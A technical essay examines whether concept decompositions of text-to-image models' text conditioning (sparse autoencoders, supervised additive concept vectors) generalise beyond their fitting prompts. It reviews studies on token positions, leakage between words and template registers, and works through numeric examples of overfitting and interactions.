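# Whether concept decompositions of a generative model's conditioning generalise beyond the prompts used to fit them

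## Text conditioning and what it means to decompose it into concepts

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, the prompt. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into lists of numbers (vectors), and the image-generating part of the model works from these vectors, which are called the conditioning. A concept decomposition approximates the conditioning as a combination of parts, each with a human-readable meaning such as "red" or "snow". If the parts hold for prompts in general, people can use them to edit images, remove unwanted content or study how the model represents meaning, but otherwise they are little more than a compact description of the prompts used to fit them.

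### From prompt to image

Software first splits a prompt such as "a red car in the snow" into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a fixed vocabulary. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens for the version of Stable Diffusion it studies. The text encoder then mixes information between tokens, so the vector at "car" can include information about "red". The encoder's output, one vector per token position, is the prompt embedding.

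Many models also use a single summary vector, the pooled embedding. It usually comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match captions with images. CLIP's text encoder places the text between a start marker and an end marker and uses the vector at the end marker to represent the whole text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), uses two CLIP text encoders and T5-XXL, a large language model that Google trained on text alone. All three are frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed while the image generator learns. The two CLIP encoders together supply a pooled vector of 2,048 numbers. The generator also receives a sequence of 154 token vectors, half from CLIP and half from T5, each with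 4,096 numbers, so a six-word prompt becomes more than 600,000 numbers.

The encoded prompt enters the generator by two routes, mainly through attention. Each position in the unfinished image computes a query, and each text vector supplies a key and a value. The position takes in a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match its query. In the older Stable Diffusion models, the image attends to the text, but the text vectors do not change (cross-attention). Stable Diffusion 3 joins the text and image sequences and lets information flow in both directions (joint attention).

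The other route is modulation. A small network combines the pooled vector with the current time step, and the result sets a scale α and a shift β for the activations s inside each block of the generator:

Mod(s) = α · s + β

Budny, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* that in Stable Diffusion 3.5 these settings depend only on the prompt and the time step, not on the unfinished image.

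Of the two routes, the pooled CLIP vector contributes much less to how well images match their prompts. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, set this vector to zero in two generators and measured the match with the CLIP score, an automatic metric. In FLUX schnell the score fell from 30.1 to 29.0 for prompts of 10 tokens and only from 33.1 to 32.8 for prompts of 77 tokens. In HiDream-Fast the score did not change. Several recent models have dropped the pooled vector.

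The generator itself starts from random noise. It works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. For training, Esser and colleagues mix a clean latent x₀ with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε,

and the network learns to predict the direction ε − x₀ from the mixture, the time t and the conditioning. To make a new picture, the sampler begins at t = 1, where there is only noise, and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps (up to 50 in their tests). Older versions predict the noise instead, but the loop is much the same. The conditioning normally stays constant from the first step to the last. Many systems also run the network without the prompt at every step and push the result away from that promptless prediction, a technique known as classifier-free guidance.

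The starting noise comes from a random number generator whose seed the user can set, so one prompt has one conditioning but can produce a practically unlimited number of images. Different seeds normally give visibly different pictures, so Esser and colleagues treated near-identical outputs from different seeds as a sign that the model had memorised a training image.

### Writing the conditioning as a sum of concepts

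Let x be a vector from the conditioning. It can be the vector at one token, or all the token vectors of a prompt laid end to end. A concept decomposition has the form

x ≈ Σₖ aₖ vₖ

where each vₖ is a concept vector and each coefficient aₖ gives the amount of that concept in x. The full set of concept vectors is the dictionary. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the known concept-extraction methods for image classifiers in this form, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the template to methods in which people choose the concepts beforehand.

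The methods differ mostly in their constraints, which *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) lists side by side. K-means clustering assigns each x exactly one dictionary entry. Principal component analysis requires the entries to be at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers. Choosing a method means assuming something about what concepts are like, and a better fit is not enough to decide between them. *A Holistic Approach* reports that, on image classifiers, non-negative matrix factorisation reconstructs worse than principal component analysis but gives particularly interpretable concepts.

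An example with three numbers shows the mechanics. Suppose the dictionary holds

- car = (2, 0, 1)
- red = (0, 3, 0)
- snow = (1, 0, 2)

and the encoder turns "a red car in the snow" into x = (3.1, 2.9, 3.4). If every concept in the prompt gets the coefficient 1, the sum is (3, 3, 3), and the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.18. If the coefficients are free, the values 0.93 for car, 0.97 for red and 1.23 for snow bring the error to zero, up to rounding. That zero is worthless as evidence. Any three vectors that do not lie in one plane can reproduce any three numbers, whatever labels they bear.

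Real dictionaries are often larger than the vectors they describe, which makes the problem worse, and sparsity is the usual remedy: only a few coefficients may differ from zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary and the coefficients together. Its encoder computes the coefficients h from x, and its decoder rebuilds x from h. In the notation of *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026),

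h = S(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here S is a function that sets most entries of h to zero, the W's are learned matrices and the b's learned offsets. The columns of W_dec are the concept vectors. A common training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

in which the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, with λ as the price of using them. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the largest coefficients.

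In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on about 800 million individual T5 token vectors from 12 million prompts. Its dictionary has 65,536 entries, sixteen times the dimension of the vectors, and about 300 are active for each token. People name an SAE's entries after training, by looking at which texts activate an entry or, as Kamenetsky and colleagues do, by comparing pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute.

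Sparsity narrows the choice of decomposition but doesn't guarantee sensible parts. If we add a fourth entry to the small dictionary, "red car in the snow" = (3, 3, 3), and set λ to 0.1, the three separate concepts give a loss of 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.48. The merged entry leaves the same error but needs only one coefficient, so its loss is 0.28. (Rescaling all entries to the same length changes the figures but not the ranking.) If the training prompts mention red cars only in snow, minimising the loss favours the merged entry, even though nobody would call it a concept.

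### Two ways to overfit

A decomposition can fit its own prompts well and fail elsewhere for two reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One familiar source of error is too little data. Suppose someone estimates the vector for "red" by subtracting the embedding of "a car in the snow" from that of "a red car in the snow". The difference also contains effects specific to that pair of sentences, such as the shift of later words by one position. These effects aren't noise in the usual sense, because a frozen encoder gives the same output every time, but averaging over many pairs largely removes them.

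The other reason is that all the prompts are of one kind. If every prompt describes a car, the average converges on the effect of "red" on cars. The encoder may well represent "red" differently in "red hair", where the colour is closer to orange, or in "red wine". If the same subject appears in every prompt, its vector also cannot be separated from that of the template around it.

A little algebra shows how the two errors combine. Let r_F be the average shift that "red" causes in prompt family F, and let the peculiarities of single pairs scatter around it with total variance σ². An average over n independent pairs has an expected squared error of σ²/n as an estimate of r_F. As an estimate of r_G, the average shift in another family G, its expected squared error is

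‖r_F − r_G‖² + σ²/n

With r_F = (0, 3, 0), r_G = (0, 2, 2) and σ² = 6, one pair gives an expected error of 6 inside the family and 11 outside it. A thousand pairs give 0.006 inside and 5.006 outside. More prompts of the same kind reduce the sampling error but leave the gap of 5 between families unchanged.

The usual safeguard in machine learning, a random split into training and test prompts, does not reveal the gap, because both halves come from family F and the test error shrinks along with σ²/n. This problem applies to *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026), which fitted predefined concepts to about 1,500 prompts with a shared pattern. More prompts with the same pattern would make the concept vectors more stable but would not show whether they work for other subjects.

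### Levels of generalisation

Any claim that a decomposition generalises therefore needs to specify what it generalises to. The claims in this literature fall into six levels, in roughly increasing order of difficulty.

1. *New seeds for the same prompt.* The conditioning is identical, so the reconstruction error cannot change. Only the effect of an edit on the image is in doubt.
2. *New wording.* "A car, bright red, on a snowy road" has nearly the same content, but the tokens sit at other positions and the encoder computes new vectors for them.
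3. *New combinations.* The fitting data contain red cars in snow and blue cars in the desert, and the test is a blue car in snow. El Harzli and colleagues define compositional generalisation in this way, as success on sets of concepts that never occurred together in training.
4. *New subjects and contexts.* The vector for "red" comes from cars and has to work on hair, wine or a sunset.
5. *Another generator with the same text encoder.* The embedding is again unchanged, and the question is whether a different image network responds to an edit in the same way.
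6. *Another text encoder.* The vectors have new coordinates and often a new length.

The results of Kamenetsky and colleagues illustrate that the order is only approximate. They took edit directions from their SAE on T5 and applied them in both Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which share that encoder. The published Stable Diffusion 3.5 images show the intended changes, but the measurements and user study cover only Flux. Two edits failed on unusual subjects. A "beard" direction turned a woman into a man, and a "green" direction turned a dog into something like a cartoon. So the directions seem to work in a different generator, at least in selected pictures, but can still fail on a new subject. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the base model entangles these concepts. That is plausible, but two pictures are not enough to tell whether the problem is the direction or the generator's response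 to it.

The field has moved from CLIP to T5 and, more recently, to general language models as text encoders, a shift that *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) traces. Qwen-Image takes its conditioning from Qwen2.5-VL, a model trained on text and images, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). *Lens* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS, chosen after training four small generators that differed only in the encoder. A dictionary of T5 vectors has no meaning in the coordinates of GPT-OSS, so using it there requires fitting it again or learning a translation between the two spaces. At most, the list of concepts and the claim that they combine by addition can carry over directly.

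### Three senses of "real structure"

At any of these levels, researchers who say that a decomposition has found real structure can mean at least three things: that it predicts the embeddings of unseen prompts, that it predicts how an edit will change the image, or that its parts are the ones the model uses.

A decomposition can predict embeddings well but images poorly, because reconstruction error weights every entry of x equally and the generator does not. In cross-attention, the text affects the image only through the keys and values, which are computed by multiplying the text vectors by matrices. A direction that these matrices shrink can account for much of the error but barely affect the image, while a small component that they amplify can affect it greatly.

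Esser and colleagues measured this slack crudely by replacing all of Stable Diffusion 3's T5 vectors with zeros and asking people to compare the images with those of the full model. The reduced model won 50% of the comparisons on aesthetics and 46% on following the prompt, where 50% means no difference, but only 38% on rendering written text. Half of the token sequence could therefore be removed with little harm to most images. How much of an embedding matters depends on the generator as well as the encoder, though. Stable Diffusion 3's training blanked out each encoder about 46% of the time, which made the model less dependent on any one of them. FLUX schnell did far worse when Starodubcev and colleagues removed T5 from it. On long prompts, its ImageReward score, an automatic estimate of human preference, dropped from 10.3 to 2.4.

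A successful edit is weak evidence about what the model ordinarily does. The pooled CLIP vector has almost no influence on FLUX schnell's images for long prompts, yet Starodubcev and colleagues steered the model through it. They computed the modulation signals for a desirable and an undesirable description, then added a multiple of the difference to the signal for the actual prompt. Raters preferred the steered images on aesthetics in 72% of comparisons. An input that has little effect in normal use can therefore still change the image when it is altered strongly enough. The same caution applies to any concept vector if the only evidence for it is that adding it changes the image.

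The hardest claim to support is that the parts match the model's own. The coefficients come from an optimisation run on the model's output, so a good fit shows only that the parts suffice to describe that output. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026), which writes CLIP embeddings as sparse sums of word vectors, states that its coefficients are fitted afterwards and are not activations measured inside CLIP. It also notes that similar reconstructions may use different words, because the dictionary is large and many of its words have similar vectors. Identifiability theory studies when the data and the assumptions allow only one answer. When they allow several, a decomposition may predict unseen embeddings and even steer images correctly, and still be one of many equally good descriptions, with no particular reason to think it is the model's own.

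## Where a prompt's content sits in the conditioning

For a short prompt, many of the numbers in the conditioning depend little on what the prompt describes. Some token positions hold only padding, and the single summary vectors that some generators use are almost the same whatever the input. A decomposition can fit those parts closely while capturing almost nothing about the concepts. It also cannot generalise to new prompts if it ties a concept to a token position that holds something else in those prompts.

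### Vectors that barely differ

In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the vector that controls modulation in six generators that take a class label instead of a text prompt. The generators were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The vector has 1,152 numbers and is the sum of a learned class embedding and a time-step embedding. For every pair of classes, they computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

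Three of the six models (MDT, MG and REPA) reach their headline similarity of above 0.99 on average. SiT has 0.985, LightningDiT 0.978 and DiT 0.900. Two models with continuous conditions, one that generates images of people in a given pose and one that generates sound for a video, both exceed 0.999.

Much of the similarity between classes comes from the time step, which all classes share at a given moment. For the class embeddings alone, the average similarities drop to between 0.52 and 0.85. REPA, the most extreme of the six, falls from 0.995 to 0.52.

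An appendix includes the modulation vector of Stable Diffusion 3, which, unlike classes and poses, depends on a text prompt. Its similarity stays above 0.99 even without the time step. Pham and colleagues did not measure the sequence of token vectors, through which most of the prompt reaches the image. The same figure may not hold for that sequence, since in AudioLDM, a sound generator that uses cross-attention, the similarity without the time step is only 0.14.

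They also set the smallest entries of REPA's vector to zero and measured the FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. Removing 39% of the entries at every step raised the FID only from 7.17 to 7.21. Removing 66% raised it to 9.22 and lowered the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, from 176 to 125. The abstract's claim that quality remains largely unaffected when two thirds of the entries are removed is therefore generous.

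Removing the eight largest entries, however, destroys the images (FID 524). Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that a few large entries hold the class information, and they find most of the variation between classes in 15 to 20 entries. But a generator that had lost only the class information would presumably still produce plausible images, so the collapse suggests that the largest entries also serve a function common to all classes.

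### What the shared mean does to a similarity score

High similarity between the vectors themselves makes almost any reconstruction look good. Take n vectors of length 1 whose average pairwise cosine is ρ, and let m be their mean. Then

‖m‖² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

and the average cosine between a vector and m is exactly ‖m‖, which approaches √ρ as n grows. With ρ = 0.99 this is 0.995. A dictionary with a single entry, the mean, would therefore reach 0.995 without distinguishing any prompt from any other. It would do just as well on unseen prompts, provided that they resemble the old ones as closely as those resemble each other.

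Suppose a better method recovers the mean plus a share f of the variance around it. Its typical cosine is then about

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) f)

For ρ = 0.99, the mean alone scores 0.995. A method that captures half of what distinguishes the prompts scores 0.9975, and one that captures nine tenths scores 0.9995, so both appear as 1.00 in a paper that rounds to two decimals. For ρ = 0.52, as for REPA's class embeddings, the mean alone would score only 0.72, and the same measure would be far more informative.

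This problem is not limited to modulation vectors. If all prompts in a family share a template and a subject, most of their tokens are the same, and their embeddings may well be similar for that reason alone. The remedy is to subtract the mean over the fitting prompts and measure the error on what is left.

### The pooled vector as a steering input

Besides FLUX schnell and HiDream-Fast, Starodubcev and colleagues tested FLUX Kontext, which edits an existing picture according to an instruction. Its edits matched the text equally well with or without the pooled CLIP vector.

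Written out for the modulation signal y, their steering method is

ŷ = y(p, t) + w · (y(p₊, t) − y(p₋, t))

Here p is the user's prompt, p₊ and p₋ describe what the user wants more and less of, t is the time step and w sets the strength. Using "long hair" and "short hair" as the two descriptions changes the hair in a portrait, and using "modern car" and "old car" changes the style of a car. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects and their attributes, putting the requested number of objects into p₊ raised FLUX schnell's counting score from 56 to 65. Too large a w produces artefacts. Using the same w in every layer can also make the image follow the prompt less closely, so the preferred version skips the first few layers.

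COSMOS is the clearest example of how much this differs from ordinary use. The generator has no pooled text input, and Starodubcev and colleagues added one by brief fine-tuning. This alone didn't help, with raters preferring the new version in 49% of comparisons on aesthetics and 43% on complexity. When guidance pushed the same input towards better-looking images, those figures rose to 60% and 70%.

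In one experiment, using guidance to correct badly drawn hands increased the image's attention to the word "hands" and related tokens. The pooled vector therefore seems to act at least partly through the token sequence.

### Which positions carry a word

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested what each token vector contains. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors at one or a few positions and replaced the rest with vectors from a prompt made only of padding. They then generated images from this mixture and had a vision-language model judge whether the prompt's object appeared. If it did, it must have come from the kept vectors, which can carry content from other tokens because the text encoder mixes the tokens before the replacement. They tested 1,053 prompts on four generators, with the main results from FLUX schnell and its T5 encoder.

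One or two tokens usually carry the meaning of a word or phrase. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector at "lic" produces a pelican. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough by itself to produce what the word or phrase described. When Kaplan and colleagues removed every token that was not enough by itself, about 98% of the images that had matched their prompt still did.

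The position of the useful token depends on the encoder. In T5 it can be anywhere in the word, and spelling and word frequency did not predict its position well. In CLIP and Gemma, where a token can take in information only from earlier tokens, it is the last token of the word or phrase. CLIP also concentrates most of the meaning in one special token, so the tokens for the words themselves carry little of it.

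Padding could also carry a prompt's content. *Padding Tone* (2025) applied the same kind of replacement to six models. In Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which all use frozen text encoders, images made from the prompt tokens with neutral padding were practically the same as normal ones, and the padding alone produced almost nothing related to the prompt. The results were different for two models whose text encoders had been trained together with the generator. In one of them, LLaMA-UNet, images made from the padding alone were closer to the normal output than images made from the words alone. A dictionary fitted only to word positions in that model would miss the content in the padding.

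### Leakage from one word to another

Even at the right position, a vector can contain information about other items in the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues took 15,950 pairs of items from the same prompt and tested whether the vectors of one item, used alone, produced the other in the picture. This happened in 10.65% of pairs, or 1,699 cases in 1,053 prompts, which is roughly 1.6 per prompt. It happened about equally often from earlier to later words and from later to earlier ones.

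The vector at one word usually doesn't encode the other words in the prompt. In "a green dog", for example, the vector at "dog" doesn't encode green. But nearby words can change which sense of a word is encoded. The vector at "pool" produces a pool table in "a pool by a table" and a swimming pool in "a pool by a chair". Similarly, "runway" becomes a fashion runway next to "businesswoman" and an airport runway next to "businessman".

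The count could be too high or too low. The automatic judge matched human judgements on 81% of the sampled cases, and it checked only for whole items, so it would miss a red that turns slightly orange near "hair".

The evidence is stronger that the fault lies in the encoder's output. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts, each with an ambiguous word whose meaning is clear to any reader from context but which the generator tends to get wrong. They re-encoded the word with only its modifiers and put the result back into the full prompt's encoding. The error rate fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX dev.

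For an additive model, leakage is an interaction, because the vector for "pool" depends on whether "table" is also in the prompt. Averaging over many prompts mixes the two senses of "pool" in proportions that depend on which prompts were sampled.

### What happens to the positions inside the generator

Generators with joint attention keep changing the text vectors after the encoder has finished. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied this mainly in Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image's encoder is a chat model, so the software wraps each prompt in a fixed template. The generator receives the prompt tokens followed by five template tokens, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

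At the encoder's output, the prompt tokens carry nearly all of the meaning. Li and colleagues averaged the template vectors of 100 prompts and substituted this average for the template vectors of 40 other prompts. This changed the vectors by 0.36 in relative length, a large error by the usual measures, but the median similarity between the images before and after was 0.99, where 1 is identical. A few prompts lost their object or got the wrong count, but classifier-free guidance largely corrected this.

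The same five template tokens become prominent inside the generator, where they receive 76% of the image-to-text attention on GenEval's short prompts. Their share falls to 29% on prompts with about 82 content tokens, but each template token still receives about seven times as much attention as each prompt token.

Attention alone doesn't prove that the tokens matter, so Li and colleagues ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" side by side and copied the queries, keys and values of individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt tokens, no banana appeared, and the picture drifted towards the portrait that the model draws for an empty prompt. When they started with the heads that attend least, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads turned the apple into a banana.

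In another test, Li and colleagues restricted what the template tokens could attend to. The apple survived when these tokens had no access to the prompt tokens, but disappeared within the first two blocks when they had no access to the image. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt's meaning passes into the image in the first block and from there into the template tokens in the second, and that later layers retrieve it from these tokens, which they call registers.

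The interventions support part of this. Copying a head also copies its values at the image positions, and some of the heads that hardly attend to the prompt attend mainly within the image. The swap therefore can't show that the template tokens encode the banana. An appendix isolates the template tokens by copying only their queries, keys and values. This disrupts the apple early on but never produces a banana, and Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens carry part of the object's identity. The template tokens seem necessary for keeping the object but not sufficient to specify it. These tests also used a single denoising step of a version of the model distilled for speed.

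Their pruning results are more practical evidence. Over the last 80% of the steps, silencing the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt lowered the GenEval score only from 76.1 to 75.5. Silencing the 288 heads that attend most to the template tokens lowered it to 69.6, and silencing random heads lowered it to 51.3. The late steps therefore largely don't need to read the prompt directly. The experiment didn't silence heads in the early steps, when the object takes shape.

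The attention pattern and the head swap both recur in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, which also use chat-style encoders. Models with CLIP or T5 have no template tokens, but padding can play a similar, weaker role. *Padding Tone* reports that in FLUX schnell, padding that is almost empty at the encoder's output picks up visual content during generation. When the prompt described a cosy living room with a raccoon on the couch, the padding alone gave the cosy style but not a faithful picture of the scene. *Seg4Diff* (2025) also shows individual padding tokens attending to distinct image regions when there is no prompt.

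### Concepts tied to a word or a position

Decomposing the encoder's output still makes sense, because the output already contains the prompt's meaning before the generator moves it around. However, replacing the template positions with an average changes the vectors a lot but barely changes most images, so those positions can distort a score for the fit.

Some methods attach a concept to its own word. ELROND, which looks for edit directions without labels, assumes that a token mainly controls its own concept. Going by Kaplan and colleagues' figures, this is reasonable for most pairs of items in T5 but unreliable for ambiguous words. It is doubtful in CLIP, because an edit to the encoded token for "red" does not change the special token, which has already absorbed "red". Word order also matters in CLIP and Gemma, where "pool" can absorb information from "table" only if "table" comes first.

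Tying a concept to a fixed position in the prompt works less well than tying it to a word. If a method learns "red" as a vector for the second position of "a red car in the snow", then in "an old red car in the snow" it adds that vector to "old". The supervised method of El Harzli and colleagues depends on position in this way. Matching concepts to words solves only part of the problem, since a word such as "pelican" takes up several positions and T5 may encode its meaning in any of them. Kaplan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise redundant tokens from their vectors alone with 83% accuracy, so a method could at least estimate which positions carry the meaning.

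The same concept vector may also mean different things before and after the generator's first blocks. Reading the text stream deeper inside Qwen-Image, at the position of "apple", could yield a vector that still resembles the concept of an apple but that the later layers hardly use.

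## Fitting predefined concepts to 1,500 prompts

With most sparse autoencoders, people have to work out what each dictionary entry means after training. El Harzli and colleagues instead define the concepts first, record which prompts contain each one, and use training only to find the numbers for each concept. They claim that the fitted concepts also work in combinations that the fitting prompts did not contain. The first version of their paper, posted on 31 January 2026, was titled *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*.

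### From a concept list to an edited image

El Harzli and colleagues name fourteen concepts, though the full list may be longer: blond hair and "brune" (brown) hair, blue and black eyes, three poses (seated, standing, on horseback), three objects (a gun, a coffee cup, a Coca-Cola) and four places (car, boat, bar, street). They generated about 1,500 prompts that combine these concepts and deliberately left some combinations out. One prompt begins "A brune girl with blue eyes on a boat" and also includes a red t-shirt, a cap and a gun.

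Each prompt's embedding, flattened into a vector, forms one column of a matrix X. A second matrix, Y, also has one column per prompt but far fewer rows. Each concept has a block of d = 10 rows in Y. A prompt's column contains ten trainable numbers in that block if the prompt contains the concept, and ten zeros otherwise. Training learns one set of ten numbers per concept, so the numbers for "blond hair" are the same in every column where they occur.

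A matrix W₂, the decoder, converts the columns of Y back into embeddings. Training adjusts W₂ and the concept blocks together to minimise

L = ‖X − W₂σ(Y)‖₂

where σ is a simple function applied to each number, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. There is no sparsity penalty, because the concept labels already fix where the zeros are. There is no encoder either. The "unconstrained feature model" of the title is a device from the theory of neural networks, in which the features are free parameters and not the output of a network that reads the data. An autoencoder suits this device because its input and its target are the same thing, so little seems lost by ignoring the input.

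Editing starts from the column of Y that belongs to one of the fitted prompts. The user removes a concept by setting its block to zero and inserts one by filling in its learned numbers. A swap does both, for example zeroing "brune hair" and filling in "blond hair". Multiplying the edited column by W₂ gives a new embedding, which the generator uses in place of the encoder's output.

The generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which Stability AI says needs only four sampling steps. El Harzli and colleagues compressed its weights to four bits each and made no other changes to it. Fitting the decoder took about 12 minutes on a single graphics card.

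Each embedding has about 1.3 million numbers. X probably contains the outputs of both the T5 and CLIP encoders, although El Harzli and colleagues attribute all the numbers to T5. Stability AI lists a maximum of 256 tokens for T5, which at 4,096 numbers per token makes only 1.05 million. Adding the 77 positions of the CLIP encoders brings the total to 1.36 million. A prompt of fewer than thirty words fills only a small part of those 333 positions, and the rest is padding. The generator also needs a pooled CLIP vector. El Harzli and colleagues do not explain where it came from for the edited prompts, but this is a minor gap because the vector usually matters little.

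### The network is an additive model

Despite its name and its training procedure, the decoder-only version is equivalent to a very simple model. El Harzli and colleagues do not make this reduction, but it follows from their definitions. Write cₖ for the ten numbers of concept k, and cut W₂ into vertical slabs W⁽ᵏ⁾, one for each block. ReLU leaves zero at zero, so the blocks of absent concepts contribute nothing, and the reconstruction of a prompt is

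x̂ = Σ W⁽ᵏ⁾σ(cₖ) = Σ vₖ

with both sums running over the concepts present in the prompt. The vector vₖ = W⁽ᵏ⁾σ(cₖ) is as long as the embedding and does not depend on what else the prompt contains. The network therefore learns one fixed vector per concept and adds them up.

The block size d does not change what the model can express. With d = 2, a block of (1, 3) and a slab whose columns are (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the concept vector 1·(2, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). A block with the single number 1 and a slab with the single column (5, 3) give the same vector. The model also remains additive if σ is replaced with another function. If σ(0) is not zero, absent concepts add a constant offset.

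El Harzli and colleagues suggest that a larger d would separate concepts more finely, although in the decoder-only version it can change how training proceeds but not the best fit that training can reach. A larger d would improve the fit in the variant with an encoder, which they describe but did not train. That encoder computes the ten numbers for "blond hair" from each prompt's own embedding, and they can differ between prompts. But because it uses the whole embedding, it could also put information about the eyes into the hair block, so a better fit would not show that the concepts had been isolated.

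The reduction also weakens the theoretical argument for expecting good combinations. El Harzli and colleagues cite results on unconstrained feature models, in which gradient descent tends to arrange features at regular angles. They infer that the blocks of different concepts should become roughly uncorrelated and interfere less. But the fitted model's predictions depend on the vectors vₖ, and the decoder can turn uncorrelated blocks into strongly correlated vectors. Also, once the concept labels are fixed, all best fits agree on every prediction that the data determine, so gradient descent's tendency toward one arrangement can affect only the predictions that the data leave open.

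The remaining problem is ordinary linear regression. Z is a table of ones and zeros showing which concepts each prompt contains, and training finds the matrix V of concept vectors that minimises ‖X − VZ‖. Standard formulas solve this directly, without gradient descent.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) applied the same kind of model to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Their prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two first appear. They approximated GPT-2 Small's internal activations by an overall mean plus one vector for the value of each attribute. To change a name, they subtracted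 the old name's vector and added the new one's.

They also compared each edit with a second intervention, which put the activations of a sentence that really contained the new value into the model, and checked whether both led to the same next word. Agreement was always above 80%. For the repeated name this is less impressive, since making no edit often gave almost as much agreement. The result concerns a language model and three attributes of one sentence type, but it shows that fixed vectors per attribute can control a network within a narrow family of prompts.

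### Why the amount of data is not the main problem

With a model this simple, 1,500 prompts are plenty. If every prompt contains one hair colour, one eye colour, one pose, one object and one place from the fourteen named concepts, the regression has only ten independent quantities to estimate for each number in the embedding, namely a baseline and nine differences between concepts. If the peculiarities of individual prompts behave like random scatter, the mean squared error they cause in the fitted values is 10/1,500, or about 0.7%, of the scatter's variance. This error would still be small with three times as many concepts.

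The number of distinct prompts is less clear. Taking one concept from each of the five groups gives only 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations. The rest of the 1,500 prompts must repeat earlier ones, leave out some concepts, or vary other details, such as clothing. With a frozen encoder, exact repeats add no information.

The narrow range of prompts is a greater risk. All six starting prompts printed in the paper describe a girl wearing a t-shirt and a hat or cap, holding a gun and looking ahead. The vector for "blond hair" may therefore not work for an old man's beard, however many prompts about the girl are used to fit it.

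### A combination the fitted prompts cannot predict

Combinations that are missing from the data raise a related problem, which a small example with two numbers per embedding makes visible. Three of the four pairings of hair and eye colour are in the fitting data:

| | Black eyes | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Brown hair | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Blond hair | (5, 1) | not fitted |

Going from brown to blond hair adds (3, 0), and going from black to blue eyes adds (0, 3). An additive model fits all three known pairings exactly and predicts (5, 1) + (0, 3) = (5, 4) for the fourth.

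Suppose the encoder actually gives (5, 6). The prediction is then off by (0, 2). This gap is an interaction, an effect that blond hair and blue eyes have together but not separately. We cannot detect it from the three fitted pairings, because the fit to them is perfect whether the true fourth vector is (5, 4), (5, 6) or (50, 60). Adding more prompts with the same three pairings would not reveal it.

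If the fourth pairing is included in the fit, the model spreads the gap over all four pairings, and each is wrong by only (0, 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 for each pairing, compared with 4 for the fourth pairing when it was held out. A low error on fitted combinations therefore does not rule out an interaction that produces a squared error sixteen times as large on a new one.

Fitting the concepts jointly, as El Harzli and colleagues do, at least avoids mixing eye colour into the estimate for hair colour when the two are correlated in the data. If each hair colour were instead estimated by averaging all prompts that contain it, the table would give (2, 2.5) for brown hair and (5, 1), the only entry, for blond hair. The difference would be (3, −1.5) instead of (3, 0), so changing the hair from brown to blond would also push the eyes towards black, because the blond girls in the data all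 have black eyes. Makelov and colleagues used such averages, which worked because their attributes were statistically independent, but they recommend regression in general.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) shows that a set of embeddings is additive if and only if the difference between two of them never depends on the concepts they share. In the example, the change from brown to blond would have to be (3, 0) for both eye colours, but it is (3, 2) for blue eyes. The paper also shows that additive embeddings can span only a few dimensions, so an arbitrary set of vectors will not be additive. When a real encoder's embeddings are close to additive, that is a property of the encoder that needs explaining.

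Trager and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP. In one of their examples, the words "green" and "house" interact, so Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws a greenhouse when the prompt is "a photo of a green house". They encoded five colours combined with four objects, concatenated the token vectors as El Harzli and colleagues do, and calculated the additive approximation. Adding the vectors for "green" and "house" to the mean produced houses painted green.

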